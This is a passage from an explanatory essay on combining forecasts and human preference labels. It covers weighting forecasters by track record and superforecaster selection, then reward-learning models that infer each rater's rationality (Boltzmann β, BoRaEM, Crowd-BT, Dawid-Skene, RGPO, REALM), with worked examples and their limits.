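Published comparisons of weighted and unweighted crowds often mix the effect of the weights with those of extremizing and of favouring recent forecasts. Satopää and colleagues tested the three separately and in combination, setting them on all the questions except the one they were predicting:

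- Weighting forecasters by past accuracy and by how often they had updated their forecast mostly reduced noise. It also slightly reduced bias and added some information.
- Using only the most recent forecasts had similar effects.
- Recalibration, which can make the average more extreme and also shift it up or down, reduced bias and added information much more than either of the other two.

Recalibrating the average forecast worked about as well alone as in any combination with other methods, so also weighting the forecasters added almost nothing. Track records may have contributed even less than this suggests, because the weights also rewarded forecasters for updating often on the question at hand.

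Prediction markets reduced noise and bias and added information without using past scores to set weights. In the one season where a comparison was possible, they improved on individual forecasts more than any of the methods that don't need past results. Markets may combine information well because traders can respond to what others seem to know. Superforecasters' forecasts had less room for improvement. Averaging them on the stretched scale worked as well as the methods fitted to past results, except shortly before a question resolved.

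### A small elite or the whole crowd

An organiser can also use past accuracy to choose a small group and count its members equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick studied this in 2014 with 90 data sets and found that small groups chosen on past accuracy did slightly better than the whole crowd. Atanasov and colleagues found a much larger difference in the Good Judgment Project's final season, when superforecasters and ordinary participants answered the same 136 questions. Both kinds of participant worked either in teams that stated probabilities or in markets. The project combined the teams' forecasts in two ways, with a plain average and with an algorithm that weighted people, favoured recent forecasts and extremized the result. These are the Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2:

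| Crowd | Teams, plain average | Teams, full algorithm | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (139 in teams, 122 in the market) | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary participants (430 in teams, 404 in the market) | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.215 |

A plain average of superforecasters beat the full algorithm applied to three times as many ordinary participants, even though the algorithm gave the most accurate ordinary participant about 16 times as much weight as a typical one. Even two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, did better than all the ordinary teams.

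The table also suggests that weighting forecasters helped little among superforecasters. The full algorithm improved the superforecaster teams' score by 0.010, while extremizing the price in the superforecasters' market, without weights, improved the score by 0.012, from 0.173 to 0.161.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters, and the project invited them to workshops, so part of their advantage could come from better teammates or more effort. The project also didn't assign them to teams or markets at random. The ordinary crowd had lost its best members, who had become superforecasters, so the comparison was only with the remaining forecasters. An organiser deciding whether to drop people needs to compare the best forecasters with the whole crowd, including the best.

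These two comparisons gave different results on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. On yes-or-no questions with at least 50 participants, the five people with the best reputations did worse as a group than everyone else combined. The top 20 to 30 did better than everyone else if the question had fewer than 200 participants. But no top group of 30 or fewer clearly beat the platform's standard forecast, which is a median of all participants' predictions that gives more weight to recent ones. Removing the 5 to 30 people with the worst reputations made that median slightly less accurate.

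Some of this may be due to how Metaculus worked. Its reputation score partly rewarded participation, so some people with low scores may simply have been new. A large crowd also has an advantage when the platform scores forecasts every day, because somebody is usually updating. A separate Metaculus algorithm, which weighted people by past performance and extremized the result, beat the median in most comparisons. Because it did both, we can't tell from its success how much the weights helped.

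A calculation shows why five selected people can be too few to beat the whole crowd, while 25 are enough. Suppose each person's forecast has an error variance of 1, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of n people's forecasts then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/n. This is 0.60 for five people, 0.52 for 25 and 0.501 for 430, so almost all the benefit of a large crowd comes from its first few dozen members. If the selected people's error variances are 10% lower than everyone else's, the average of five of them has an error variance of 0.54, which is still worse than the whole crowd's 0.501. The average of 25 of them has an error variance of 0.47, which is better.

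But the 10% advantage has to last. Rankings only partly persist, so the people at the top of one season's leaderboard usually stand out less in the next. The Good Judgment Project could choose well because it had thousands of participants and several seasons of results.

### Behaviour as a substitute for a record

Organisers of a new tournament who can't wait for questions to resolve can still look for signs of skill in how people behave. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried 21 ways of combining forecasts, many of them based on such signs. Some gave more weight to people who stated narrow ranges around their estimates, changed their minds after discussion or gave precise figures such as 63% instead of 65%. Others gave more weight to people who wrote longer comments, offered more reasons or did well on a quiz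 about statistics and research methods.

They tested as many of these methods as the data allowed on two sets of geopolitical forecasts. Only the third data set was detailed enough to test all 21 methods. In it, 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. The methods' Brier scores differed little, ranging from 0.11 to 0.15 on the research findings, from 0.09 to 0.10 on one set of geopolitical forecasts, and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the other.

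The best method overall was an extremized average, which uses no information about the forecasters. It did well partly because Hanea and colleagues chose how far to push the average away from 50% using the same questions on which they scored it. For the research findings, they turned an average of 60% into about 77%. This helps when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was on more than 84% of the questions in these data, but it makes errors worse when the average is on the wrong side.

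Most of the weighted methods beat the plain average, and four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on the research findings took narrow ranges into account. But Hanea and colleagues say it is unclear whether weights based on behaviour are worth the effort, because there were only 25 findings and the differences were small.

A trait that predicts individual accuracy can also work poorly as a weight. In the same data, people who gave more distinct reasons tended to be more accurate, yet weighting forecasts by the number of reasons gave some of the worst Brier scores. The weights may have been too crude, or the people who gave many reasons may have been accurate in similar ways, so that favouring them reduced the benefit of averaging. Participants could also discuss the findings in person, so their written comments may not have included all their reasons.

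SAGE's results are more encouraging for organisers without a record of past accuracy. Its weights based on tests and demographics beat equal weights and came close to the best weights for volunteers. But SAGE had scored earlier forecasts to learn how much each trait should count, which an organiser with no earlier forecasts can't do. The volunteers also spent an average of 51 minutes on the tests. For the paid workers, SAGE cut the tests to about a third of the length, with little loss in predictive power.

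### Does a record transfer to another field?

Skill seems to transfer fairly well between similar tasks. Budescu and Chen found that people who made large contributions on one subject, such as politics, tended to do so on others, such as business or military affairs. Skill also carried over between ways of forecasting. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who became superforecasters by doing well in a prediction market, and then had to state probabilities, were about as accurate as new superforecasters who had been stating probabilities all along.

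AI questions are a harder test, because they require technical knowledge that most geopolitical questions don't. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. If an organiser had combined forecasts from superforecasters and AI experts, giving the superforecasters more weight for their record in geopolitics would have made the combined forecast worse.

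This is a reason not to assume that a forecasting record in geopolitics carries over to AI, but it doesn't show that such a record is worthless there. Todd compared groups, so we can't tell whether the superforecasters with the best records did better on AI than those with weaker ones. The questions were also closely related, so someone who expected slow progress would have missed in the same direction on many of them, and someone who always expected fast progress could have built an excellent record in those 18 months without much skill.

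Some forecasts about AI were close to the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the best results on several AI benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The same respondents could look excellent or poor depending on the benchmark used to score them, so a useful track record in AI forecasting would need questions about several kinds of progress.

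## How does reward learning infer a rater's rationality from choices?

Annotators rarely find out which of two chatbot answers was better, whereas forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened. Researchers who want to weight annotators therefore often estimate each person's rationality, β, from the choices alone. They look for the answer scores and β values that together make the observed choices most probable.

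### The Boltzmann-rational model

As described earlier, β multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, a rater with β = 0.5 picks A about 62% of the time. This rises to 73% for β = 1 and 88% for β = 2, and falls to 27% for β = −1. Any rater with a positive β picks the better answer more often when the gap is wider. With a gap of 4 points, even a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 88% of the time.

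This is the Boltzmann-rational model, named after a formula of the same form in physics. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalize it to any number of options, making the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of β times its reward. If three options have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula. Suppose we know only how far, on average, the reward of a person's choice falls short of the best option's. The Boltzmann distribution matches that average and assumes nothing more, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

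The meaning of β varies between papers. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020), a higher β means more random choices, the reverse of the convention here. Direct preference optimization also has a β, but it controls how far the trained model may drift from its starting point and is unrelated to raters.

### Why β acts as a weight

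If the better answer scores Δ higher, the rater's odds of choosing it are e^(βΔ) to 1, so the log-odds are βΔ. The earlier yes-or-no example showed that the best weight for a vote is the log-odds that the voter is right. Raters who judge the same pair face the same Δ, so their best weights are proportional to β. Weighting by β is therefore the log-odds rule, with each rater's accuracy inferred from choices instead of measured on test questions.

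The members of the earlier panel were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. If the gap was 1, their values of β are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, the same as their log-odds weights. On a harder pair with a gap of 0.5, the model predicts accuracies of 75%, 55% and 55%. The log-odds halve, but the strong rater still deserves 5.4 times the weight of each weak one. So if the model is right, β separates a rater's reliability from the difficulty of the questions, which a percentage of correct answers can't do.

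In the 3–2 split from the first section, setting β = 0 for the two random clickers and β = 1 for everyone else changes the best-fitting gap from about 0.4 in favour of A to 0.69 in favour of B.

How much a choice changes the scores also depends on how surprising it is. During fitting, each choice pulls the gap in its own direction with a strength of β times the probability the model currently gives the opposite choice. If the current gap is 1, a rater with β = 2 pulls with a strength of 0.24 when picking the higher-scoring answer, but 1.76 in the other direction when picking the lower-scoring one. For a rater with β = 0.5, the figures are 0.19 and 0.31. Reliable raters therefore have the most influence when they disagree with the current scores.

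### Estimating the scores and β together

If we knew the scores, we could estimate each rater's β from how well their choices fit them, and if we knew each β, we could weight the choices to estimate the scores. Since we know neither, algorithms usually alternate between the two. Jin and colleagues proposed a model in 2020 that they fitted by adjusting the scores and β in small steps. Shejole and colleagues use the same model, but their algorithm, BoRaEM, alternates between solving directly for the scores and for β.

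In this example, three raters each compare three chatbots, A, B and C, in pairs, with ten prompts per pair. Each chatbot has a single score.

| Rater | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–2 | 9–1 | 7–3 |
| 2 | 7–3 | 8–2 | 6–4 |
| 3 | 6–4 | 4–6 | 1–9 |

BoRaEM starts by giving every rater a β of 0.8 and every chatbot a score of 0.

The logistic formula has no simple solution for the best scores, so the algorithm approximates each comparison's log-probability with a parabola, which does. A number κ sets how sharply the parabola curves. If x is the rater's β times the current score gap between the winner and the loser, then

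κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x), or 1/4 when x = 0

κ shrinks as the gap grows in either direction, to 0.23 when x is 1 and 0.12 when x is 4. All the scores start at 0, so every κ starts at 0.25.

Next come the scores. For each chatbot, over all the comparisons it took part in,

score = [½ × (sum of β over wins − sum of β over losses) + sum of (κβ² × opponent's score)] / (sum of κβ²)

A win adds half the rater's β to the numerator and a loss subtracts half of it, so β weights each vote. The opponents' scores appear because beating a strong chatbot counts for more than beating a weak one. The algorithm solves these equations for all the chatbots at once and sets the average score to zero. In the first round all the raters have the same β, so in this example each score is wins minus losses, divided by 36. A won 42 of its 60 comparisons, B won 23 and C won 25, which gives scores of 0.67, −0.39 and −0.28,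 so C ranks slightly above B when the raters have equal weights.

The last step is to re-estimate β. For each comparison a rater made, let d be the score of the chatbot they chose minus the score of the one they rejected. Then

β = ½ × (sum of d) / (sum of κd²)

Agreeing with the scores raises β, and it counts for more when the gap is large. For rater 1, the ten comparisons of A and B contribute a net six choices in favour of A, each worth 1.06. The other two pairs contribute 8 × 0.94 and 4 × −0.11, for a total of 13.4. The denominator is 5.05, so β is 6.72/5.05 = 1.33. The same calculation gives 0.96 for rater 2 and 0.11 for rater 3. (Shejole and colleagues list the β step before the score step. With every score at zero, that step would have nothing to work with, so the example does the scores first.)

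If we now recalculate the scores with these weights, B overtakes C:

| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| After one update of β | 0.70 | −0.14 | −0.56 |

Rater 3 chose A as often as they rejected it, favoured C by a net ten choices and rejected B by a net ten, so the sum of d for rater 3 is ten times C's score minus ten times B's. This sum was positive while C was ahead, but it turns negative once B overtakes C, and the next update gives rater 3 a β of −0.34. The algorithm then counts rater 3's votes in reverse, which pushes B further ahead of C. Rater 3's choices are the same throughout, and they don't show whether this person misread the instructions or noticed something about C that the others missed.

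In each round, BoRaEM repeats the score and β steps and recalculates κ. It stops when the average log-probability of the observed choices improves by less than a millionth. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round gets close to the best solution for that round's parabolas, but their conditions are far from normal use. The scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would pick the best answer over the worst only 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also exceed the number of raters times the number of items. In one of their own datasets, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, but the proof would require more than 37 million. Support for using the algorithm therefore has to come from tests on data.

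By default, the algorithm also shrinks its estimates of β by adding 1 to the denominator of the formula. This changes the first estimates in the example from 1.33, 0.96 and 0.11 to 1.11, 0.80 and 0.09. The effect is much larger for a rater with little data. With κ at 0.25, a rater who has made one choice, in line with a score gap of 1, gets a β of 0.4 instead of 2. After 100 such choices, the rater's β is 1.92.

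This pulls β towards zero, whereas the shrinkage formula given earlier pulls each estimate towards the group average. BoRaEM therefore initially treats a new rater much like a spammer. That is sensible on a platform where many raters click at random, but a developer with a team of screened annotators would probably do better to assume that a new annotator is about as good as the rest.

### Fixing the scale

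The choices depend only on β times the score gap, so they can't determine the size of either one separately. If we double every score and halve every β, the model predicts the same choices. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the predictions unchanged. Without a convention that fixes the scale and zero point of the scores, an algorithm could drift between very different solutions that fit the choices equally well.

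After each round, BoRaEM shifts the scores to average zero and multiplies them by a factor that makes their root-mean-square 1. It then divides every β by the same factor. In the example, the scores become 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, and the first estimates of β become 0.69, 0.50 and 0.06. Fixing the average β at 1 would work just as well.

Because of this, a rater's β is meaningful only relative to the β of other raters in the same fit. Suppose the same annotators first compare a strong chatbot with a weak one, and then two chatbots of similar quality. The first pair's true scores are further apart, but rescaling gives both pairs the same spread. The annotators therefore get a higher β on the first task, although they are no more careful. For this reason, a developer shouldn't reuse a cut-off such as "drop anyone below 0.3" on a different dataset.

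The sign of the scores is also a convention, because multiplying every score and every β by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. The choices therefore fit equally well whether most raters prefer the better answer or the worse one. Starting every rater's β at +0.8 settles this by assuming that raters are better than chance overall. The exact starting value matters much less, because a different positive value mainly rescales the first set of scores.

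### Mistakes on easy questions

In the Boltzmann model, a rater with a positive β makes most of their mistakes on close calls and almost none on obvious ones. Real annotators also misread questions and click the wrong button, which can happen however obvious the answer is. An earlier method, Crowd-BT, allows for this. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each rater a number η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If S is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, then

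P(a rater chooses A over B) = η × S + (1 − η) × (1 − S)

A perfect rater has η = 1, a spammer has η = 0.5, and someone who always reverses the answer has η = 0. For values above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to a rater who judges properly some of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. A rater with η = 0.8, for example, judges properly 60% of the time.

The two models can predict the same accuracy for a rater on hard questions but different accuracy on easy ones. With a score gap of 1, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 picks the better answer 64% of the time, and so does a Boltzmann rater with β = 0.57. With a gap of 5, the first is right 80% of the time and the second 95%. In Crowd-BT, accuracy never rises above η, so a vote never counts for more than the log-odds of η, which is 1.39 here. The Boltzmann model has no such limit, so a few careless slips on obvious pairs can lower the estimated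 β of an otherwise good rater.

Chen and colleagues also alternate between fitting the scores and fitting the raters. They recommend starting every rater at η = 1 as long as the raters are on average better than spammers. If there may be too many spammers or malicious raters for that, they suggest starting each rater at the share of test questions they answered correctly. Test questions are only a fallback in the original paper, although Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as needing them to set each rater's starting value. When no expert can supply the answers, Chen and colleagues propose using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged and on which at least 90% agree. This produces an approximate answer key, but it covers only questions that most of the crowd finds easy and includes any mistake that nearly everyone shares.

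### Tables of errors instead of scores

A much older approach uses no scores. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often different observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The method is still in use, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* illustrates it with anaesthetists who rate the health of the same patients.

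The method estimates a table for each rater, showing how often the rater gives each answer for each possible truth. For comparisons of two chatbot answers, one annotator's table might look like this:

| Truth | Says A | Says tie | Says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Tie | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B is better | 5% | 35% | 60% |

This annotator often votes for a tie. Their vote for A is strong evidence that A is better, because they are 12 times as likely to cast it when A is better as when B is. Their vote for a tie is no evidence about which answer is better, because they are equally likely to cast it in either case. A single β for this annotator can't capture the difference between these votes.

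The estimation again alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability of each possible true answer for a pair, by multiplying how common that answer is overall by the probability of each vote if that answer were true. Suppose A is better in 40% of pairs, B is better in 40%, and 20% are ties. Two annotators, both with the vote probabilities in the table above, judge a pair, and one says A while the other says tie. The products are 0.4 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.084 for A, 0.016 for a tie and 0.007 for B. Dividing A's product by the sum of all three gives a probability of about 79% that A is better.

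The second step recalculates the tables using these probabilities as fractional counts. The annotator who said A gets 0.79 of a count in the cell for correctly saying A, and the remaining 0.21 is split between the other two cells in that column. The algorithm also updates its estimate of how common each true answer is, then returns to the first step. If there are only two possible answers, equally common and equally easy to recognise, the first step is exactly the log-odds rule, with accuracies estimated from agreement.

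Error tables are more flexible than β, but they need more data. A three-by-three table has six free numbers per rater, because each row must add up to 100%. Dawid and Skene's model also doesn't use judgments of one pair to predict the answer for another. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will prefer A to C, while Dawid and Skene's model treats A against C as a new question. It therefore depends on several people judging the same pair. It also assumes that all pairs with the same true answer are equally hard.

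Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use these tables to train language models. Their method, RGPO, converts every judgment into A, tie or B and estimates the tables. It then gives each pair its most probable true label and discards the ties. On MultiPref, RGPO labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so much of the effect comes from removing pairs rather than reversing them.

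RGPO also makes some of the remaining pairs count for more than others. Each annotator gets a reliability score, the average of the three correct cells in their table (67% in the example above). The method adds up these scores for the annotators who chose A and for those who chose B, and calculates from the two shares how strongly they agree. This agreement s runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The pair's contribution to the training loss is then multiplied by

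½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, the multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.64 for a 4–1 split and 0.51 for a 3–2 split. It always lies between 0.5 and 1 whatever λ is, so an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

The reliability scores also treat raters more equally than the log-odds rule would. An annotator who chooses among the three labels at random scores one third, so their vote still gets half the weight of a vote from an annotator who scores two thirds. Under the log-odds rule, the random annotator's vote would get no weight. This difference affects only the multiplier, since RGPO uses the full tables to decide which answer won.

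Huang and colleagues' results show that the tables can be fragile. Most of the 227 MultiPref annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few fell below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled very few pairs. The update formulas don't include shrinkage, so a few unlucky early labels can distort such annotators' scores. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in, assigning all the first-listed ratings to "annotator" 1. Rating patterns differed across the six positions, but a developer can't use a position's reliability score to decide which people to trust.

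### Different β for different feedback and questions

So far each rater has had a single β, but Jeon and colleagues' general formula allows a separate one for every piece of feedback. Their work is about robots, which can learn from many kinds of human behaviour besides comparisons. The formula treats a demonstration as a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task, and switching the robot off as a choice not to let it continue. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same framework for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

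People may be much better at giving some kinds of feedback than others. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off. They told people which reward to aim for and measured how closely their feedback followed it. These tasks serve as test questions, so the result is a track record expressed as a β. In simulations of a robot moving around a grid, 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards were enough for the estimated β to work about as well as the true one.

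Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 2. If the algorithm assumes that β is 0.5, this choice has a probability of 27% under the true rewards, so it is only weak evidence against them. If the algorithm assumes that β is 2, the probability is 1.8%, so the same mistake is strong evidence against them. When the assumed β is too low, the algorithm mostly learns more slowly from good choices.

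This argument applies when the scale of the rewards is fixed in advance. When an algorithm like BoRaEM estimates the scores and β together, overestimating every rater's β by the same factor only makes the scores smaller, so the danger is overestimating one rater's β relative to the others'.

A fitted β can partly make up for biases that the model doesn't describe. In the simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who demonstrated paths on the grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved learning from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

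Reliability can also depend on the subject. Suppose a doctor has a β of 2 on medical questions and 0.5 on programming questions, and a programmer has the reverse. With a single β each, they would get the same weight, and their disagreements would be ties. With a separate β for each subject and a score gap of 1, the doctor is right about 82% of the time when they disagree about a medical question.

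*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) modelled this by making β depend on the question. Each simulated teacher had an area of expertise where β was highest, and β was lower for questions further from it. Four teachers compared clips of a simulated agent learning either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk. Sending each question to the teacher with the highest β for it, rather than a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the balancing task and from 259 to 890 on walking. With only five runs each, the balancing results varied widely, but the walking results were clearer.

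These experiments gave the algorithm every teacher's β for every question. A developer would have to estimate these values, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman reported that their first attempts suggested this would be hard. One reason is that splitting the data makes each estimate noisier. Suppose a rater has a true β of 1 and makes 500 comparisons, all with a score gap of 1. Even if the scores were known exactly, the estimate of β would have a standard error of about 0.10. If the comparisons were spread evenly over ten subjects, the estimate for each subject would have a standard error of about 0.32. Separate estimates are worthwhile only if the rater's β varies by more than that between subjects, unless the developer also shrinks each estimate towards the rater's overall β.

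## What does inferred rationality measure when there is no answer key?

Inferred rationality measures how closely a rater's choices match the scores that best fit the whole group's choices. A high β therefore shows agreement with the group. It shows good judgment only if raters make their mistakes independently and most of them are better than chance.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

Under those two conditions, agreement really can reveal accuracy without an answer key. Suppose raters say which of two answers is better, and raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let c₁₂ be twice their rate of agreement, minus 1. If their mistakes are independent,

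c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With a third rater there are three such equations, which we can solve for each accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

In the earlier panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the strong rater agrees with each weak rater 58% of the time, and the weak raters agree with each other 52% of the time. This makes c₁₂ and c₁₃ 0.16 and c₂₃ 0.04. The organiser can then identify the best rater without knowing any of the answers, because (2p₁ − 1)² is 0.64 and p₁ is therefore 90%.

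A square root can be positive or negative, though, so accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement. As with the sign of β, the organiser has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

The raters' independence matters just as much. If one weak rater copies the other, they agree every time and c₂₃ rises to 1. The formula then puts the accuracy of both weak raters at 100% and that of the strong rater at 58%. β also accounts for the size of the score gaps, but it relies on the same kind of evidence and has the same weakness.

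### A shared bias

Raters can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose a developer wants accurate answers and asks five annotators to compare pairs. Three always choose the longer answer, and two always choose the more accurate one. In half of the pairs, the longer answer is also more accurate, so all five agree. In the other half, the shorter answer is more accurate, and the longer one wins 3–2.

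If the fitted scores put the longer answer ahead by the same margin in every pair, the two accurate raters agree with the scores half the time. Their agreements and disagreements cancel, so their estimated β is exactly zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random. The three other raters always agree with the scores, so they look perfectly rational, even though they choose the more accurate answer only half the time.

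A real fit takes longer to get there because unanimous pairs get larger score gaps than split ones. With separate scores for each pair and no shrinkage, the accurate raters' β in BoRaEM is 67% of the others' after the first round, 47% after the second and 35% after the third. The likelihood keeps improving as this ratio falls towards zero.

Equal weights also favour the longer answer on the conflicting pairs, but less strongly. The table shows the fitted probability of preferring the longer answer on those pairs. For inferred weights, this is the probability for the three raters with the highest β.

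| How often raters follow their own criterion | Equal weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | Approaches 100% |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 90% |

In the second row, the best fit gives the two accurate raters a β of exactly zero. A developer who sees a 60% preference at least knows that the annotators disagreed about these pairs. Inferred weights hide this disagreement by treating the minority's votes as noise.

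β also depends on who else is on the panel. If two more annotators who always choose the accurate answer join, they form a majority of four to three. A new fit would then give the accurate raters the highest β and the other three a β near zero, although none of the original five has changed how they choose.

### When unreliable raters are the majority

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on panels of known accuracy. REALM fine-tunes a language model on labels from several annotators and learns a number β for each. It treats each label as coming from the model's own prediction with probability β and from a random guess otherwise. The simulations used five multiple-choice datasets and panels of three annotators. In the hardest panel, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%.

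In tests by Ghiasvand and colleagues, REALM ranked the annotators correctly on all five datasets and with all three panels. On the four datasets with three or more options, its β for annotators who were right 90% of the time was between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, which has two options per question, their β was only 0.28 in the hardest panel. It should have been about 0.8, because a random guess between two options is right half the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the model's predictions are hard to tell from random guesses when there are only two options. This matters for human feedback because most comparisons of chatbot answers also have two options.

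The PIQA test is also harder than it looks. On two-option questions, a rater who is right only 10% of the time does far worse than guessing, so most raters on the hardest panel were systematically wrong. REALM doesn't allow negative β, so it can ignore or follow their votes but can't reverse them.

REALM mostly ignored the majority's wrong answers, probably because the language model already contained some relevant information from its earlier training. In Ghiasvand and colleagues' tests, a mid-sized model's accuracy on PIQA was 66% when β adapted quickly but 41%, worse than chance, when β adapted slowly. With slow adaptation, the model seems to have learned the majority's wrong answers before REALM could discount them.

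Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, not the questions, so it had no such protection. In a version of the test where all three annotators labeled every question, training on its combined labels gave worse results on all five datasets than training on every label with equal weight. On PIQA it scored 35%, compared with 48% for equal weights and 65% for REALM.

REALM also worked on labels from real crowd workers. It beat equal weighting and Dawid and Skene's method on three datasets where annotators' quality varied widely. The variation was wide partly because Ghiasvand and colleagues had selected the best and worst annotators. On a fourth dataset, with trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

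Relying on what a model has already learned makes sense for questions of fact, but on a question about values it could mean treating annotators who share the model's leanings as the experts.

### Why a careful rater can have a low β

The two accurate raters in the example have a β like a random clicker's, even though they are neither careless nor confused. A low β is ambiguous even when everyone shares the same ranking. A rater could have half the β of the others because they care half as much about every difference between answers, or because they care as much but make more mistakes, and their choices would look the same in either case.

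| Possible cause of a low β | What would reveal it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Wrong choices even on obvious pairs | Lower the rater's weight |
| Harder questions | β rises when the rater judges the same pairs as others | Give raters overlapping pairs |
| Near-indifference | The rater often chooses a tie when one is available | Allow ties |
| Different use of the scale | The same ranking of answers, but milder ratings | Rescale the ratings |
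| Fatigue or stress | Choices shift late in a session or after upsetting material | Change the working conditions |
| No settled preference | Different choices when the same question comes back | Discount the question |
| Different values, or a different reading of the instructions | Stable choices that differ from the group's in a consistent way | Clarify the instructions or decide whose standard applies |

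The scale can affect β if the developer turns mild ratings into ties, because a reserved rater then seems to miss real differences.

Asking some questions twice is an easy way to separate several of these causes. A random clicker repeats their first choice half the time, while the two accurate raters in the example would repeat theirs every time. This test doesn't require known answers either, but it compares each rater's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with the group's.

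Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such repeats in existing data. In PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

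Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. Some people have no real opinion but answer because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. A response can also be a measurement artifact, for example if the rater misread the task, or a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and the answer were identical both times as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference that was still unsettled. The categories depend partly on what the exchange was about, so these counts involve some judgment, and they cover only inconsistent ratings.

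Ratings also varied with wording. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing. In 17% of cases where the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

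Developers could therefore give less weight to inconsistent raters, but this can change the overall verdicts as well as reduce noise. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings could come from the scale, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

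Repeats also can't reveal that raters are applying different criteria. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, but the one with the less common reading will get the lower β. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or checking whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

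### Shifts that affect many raters at once

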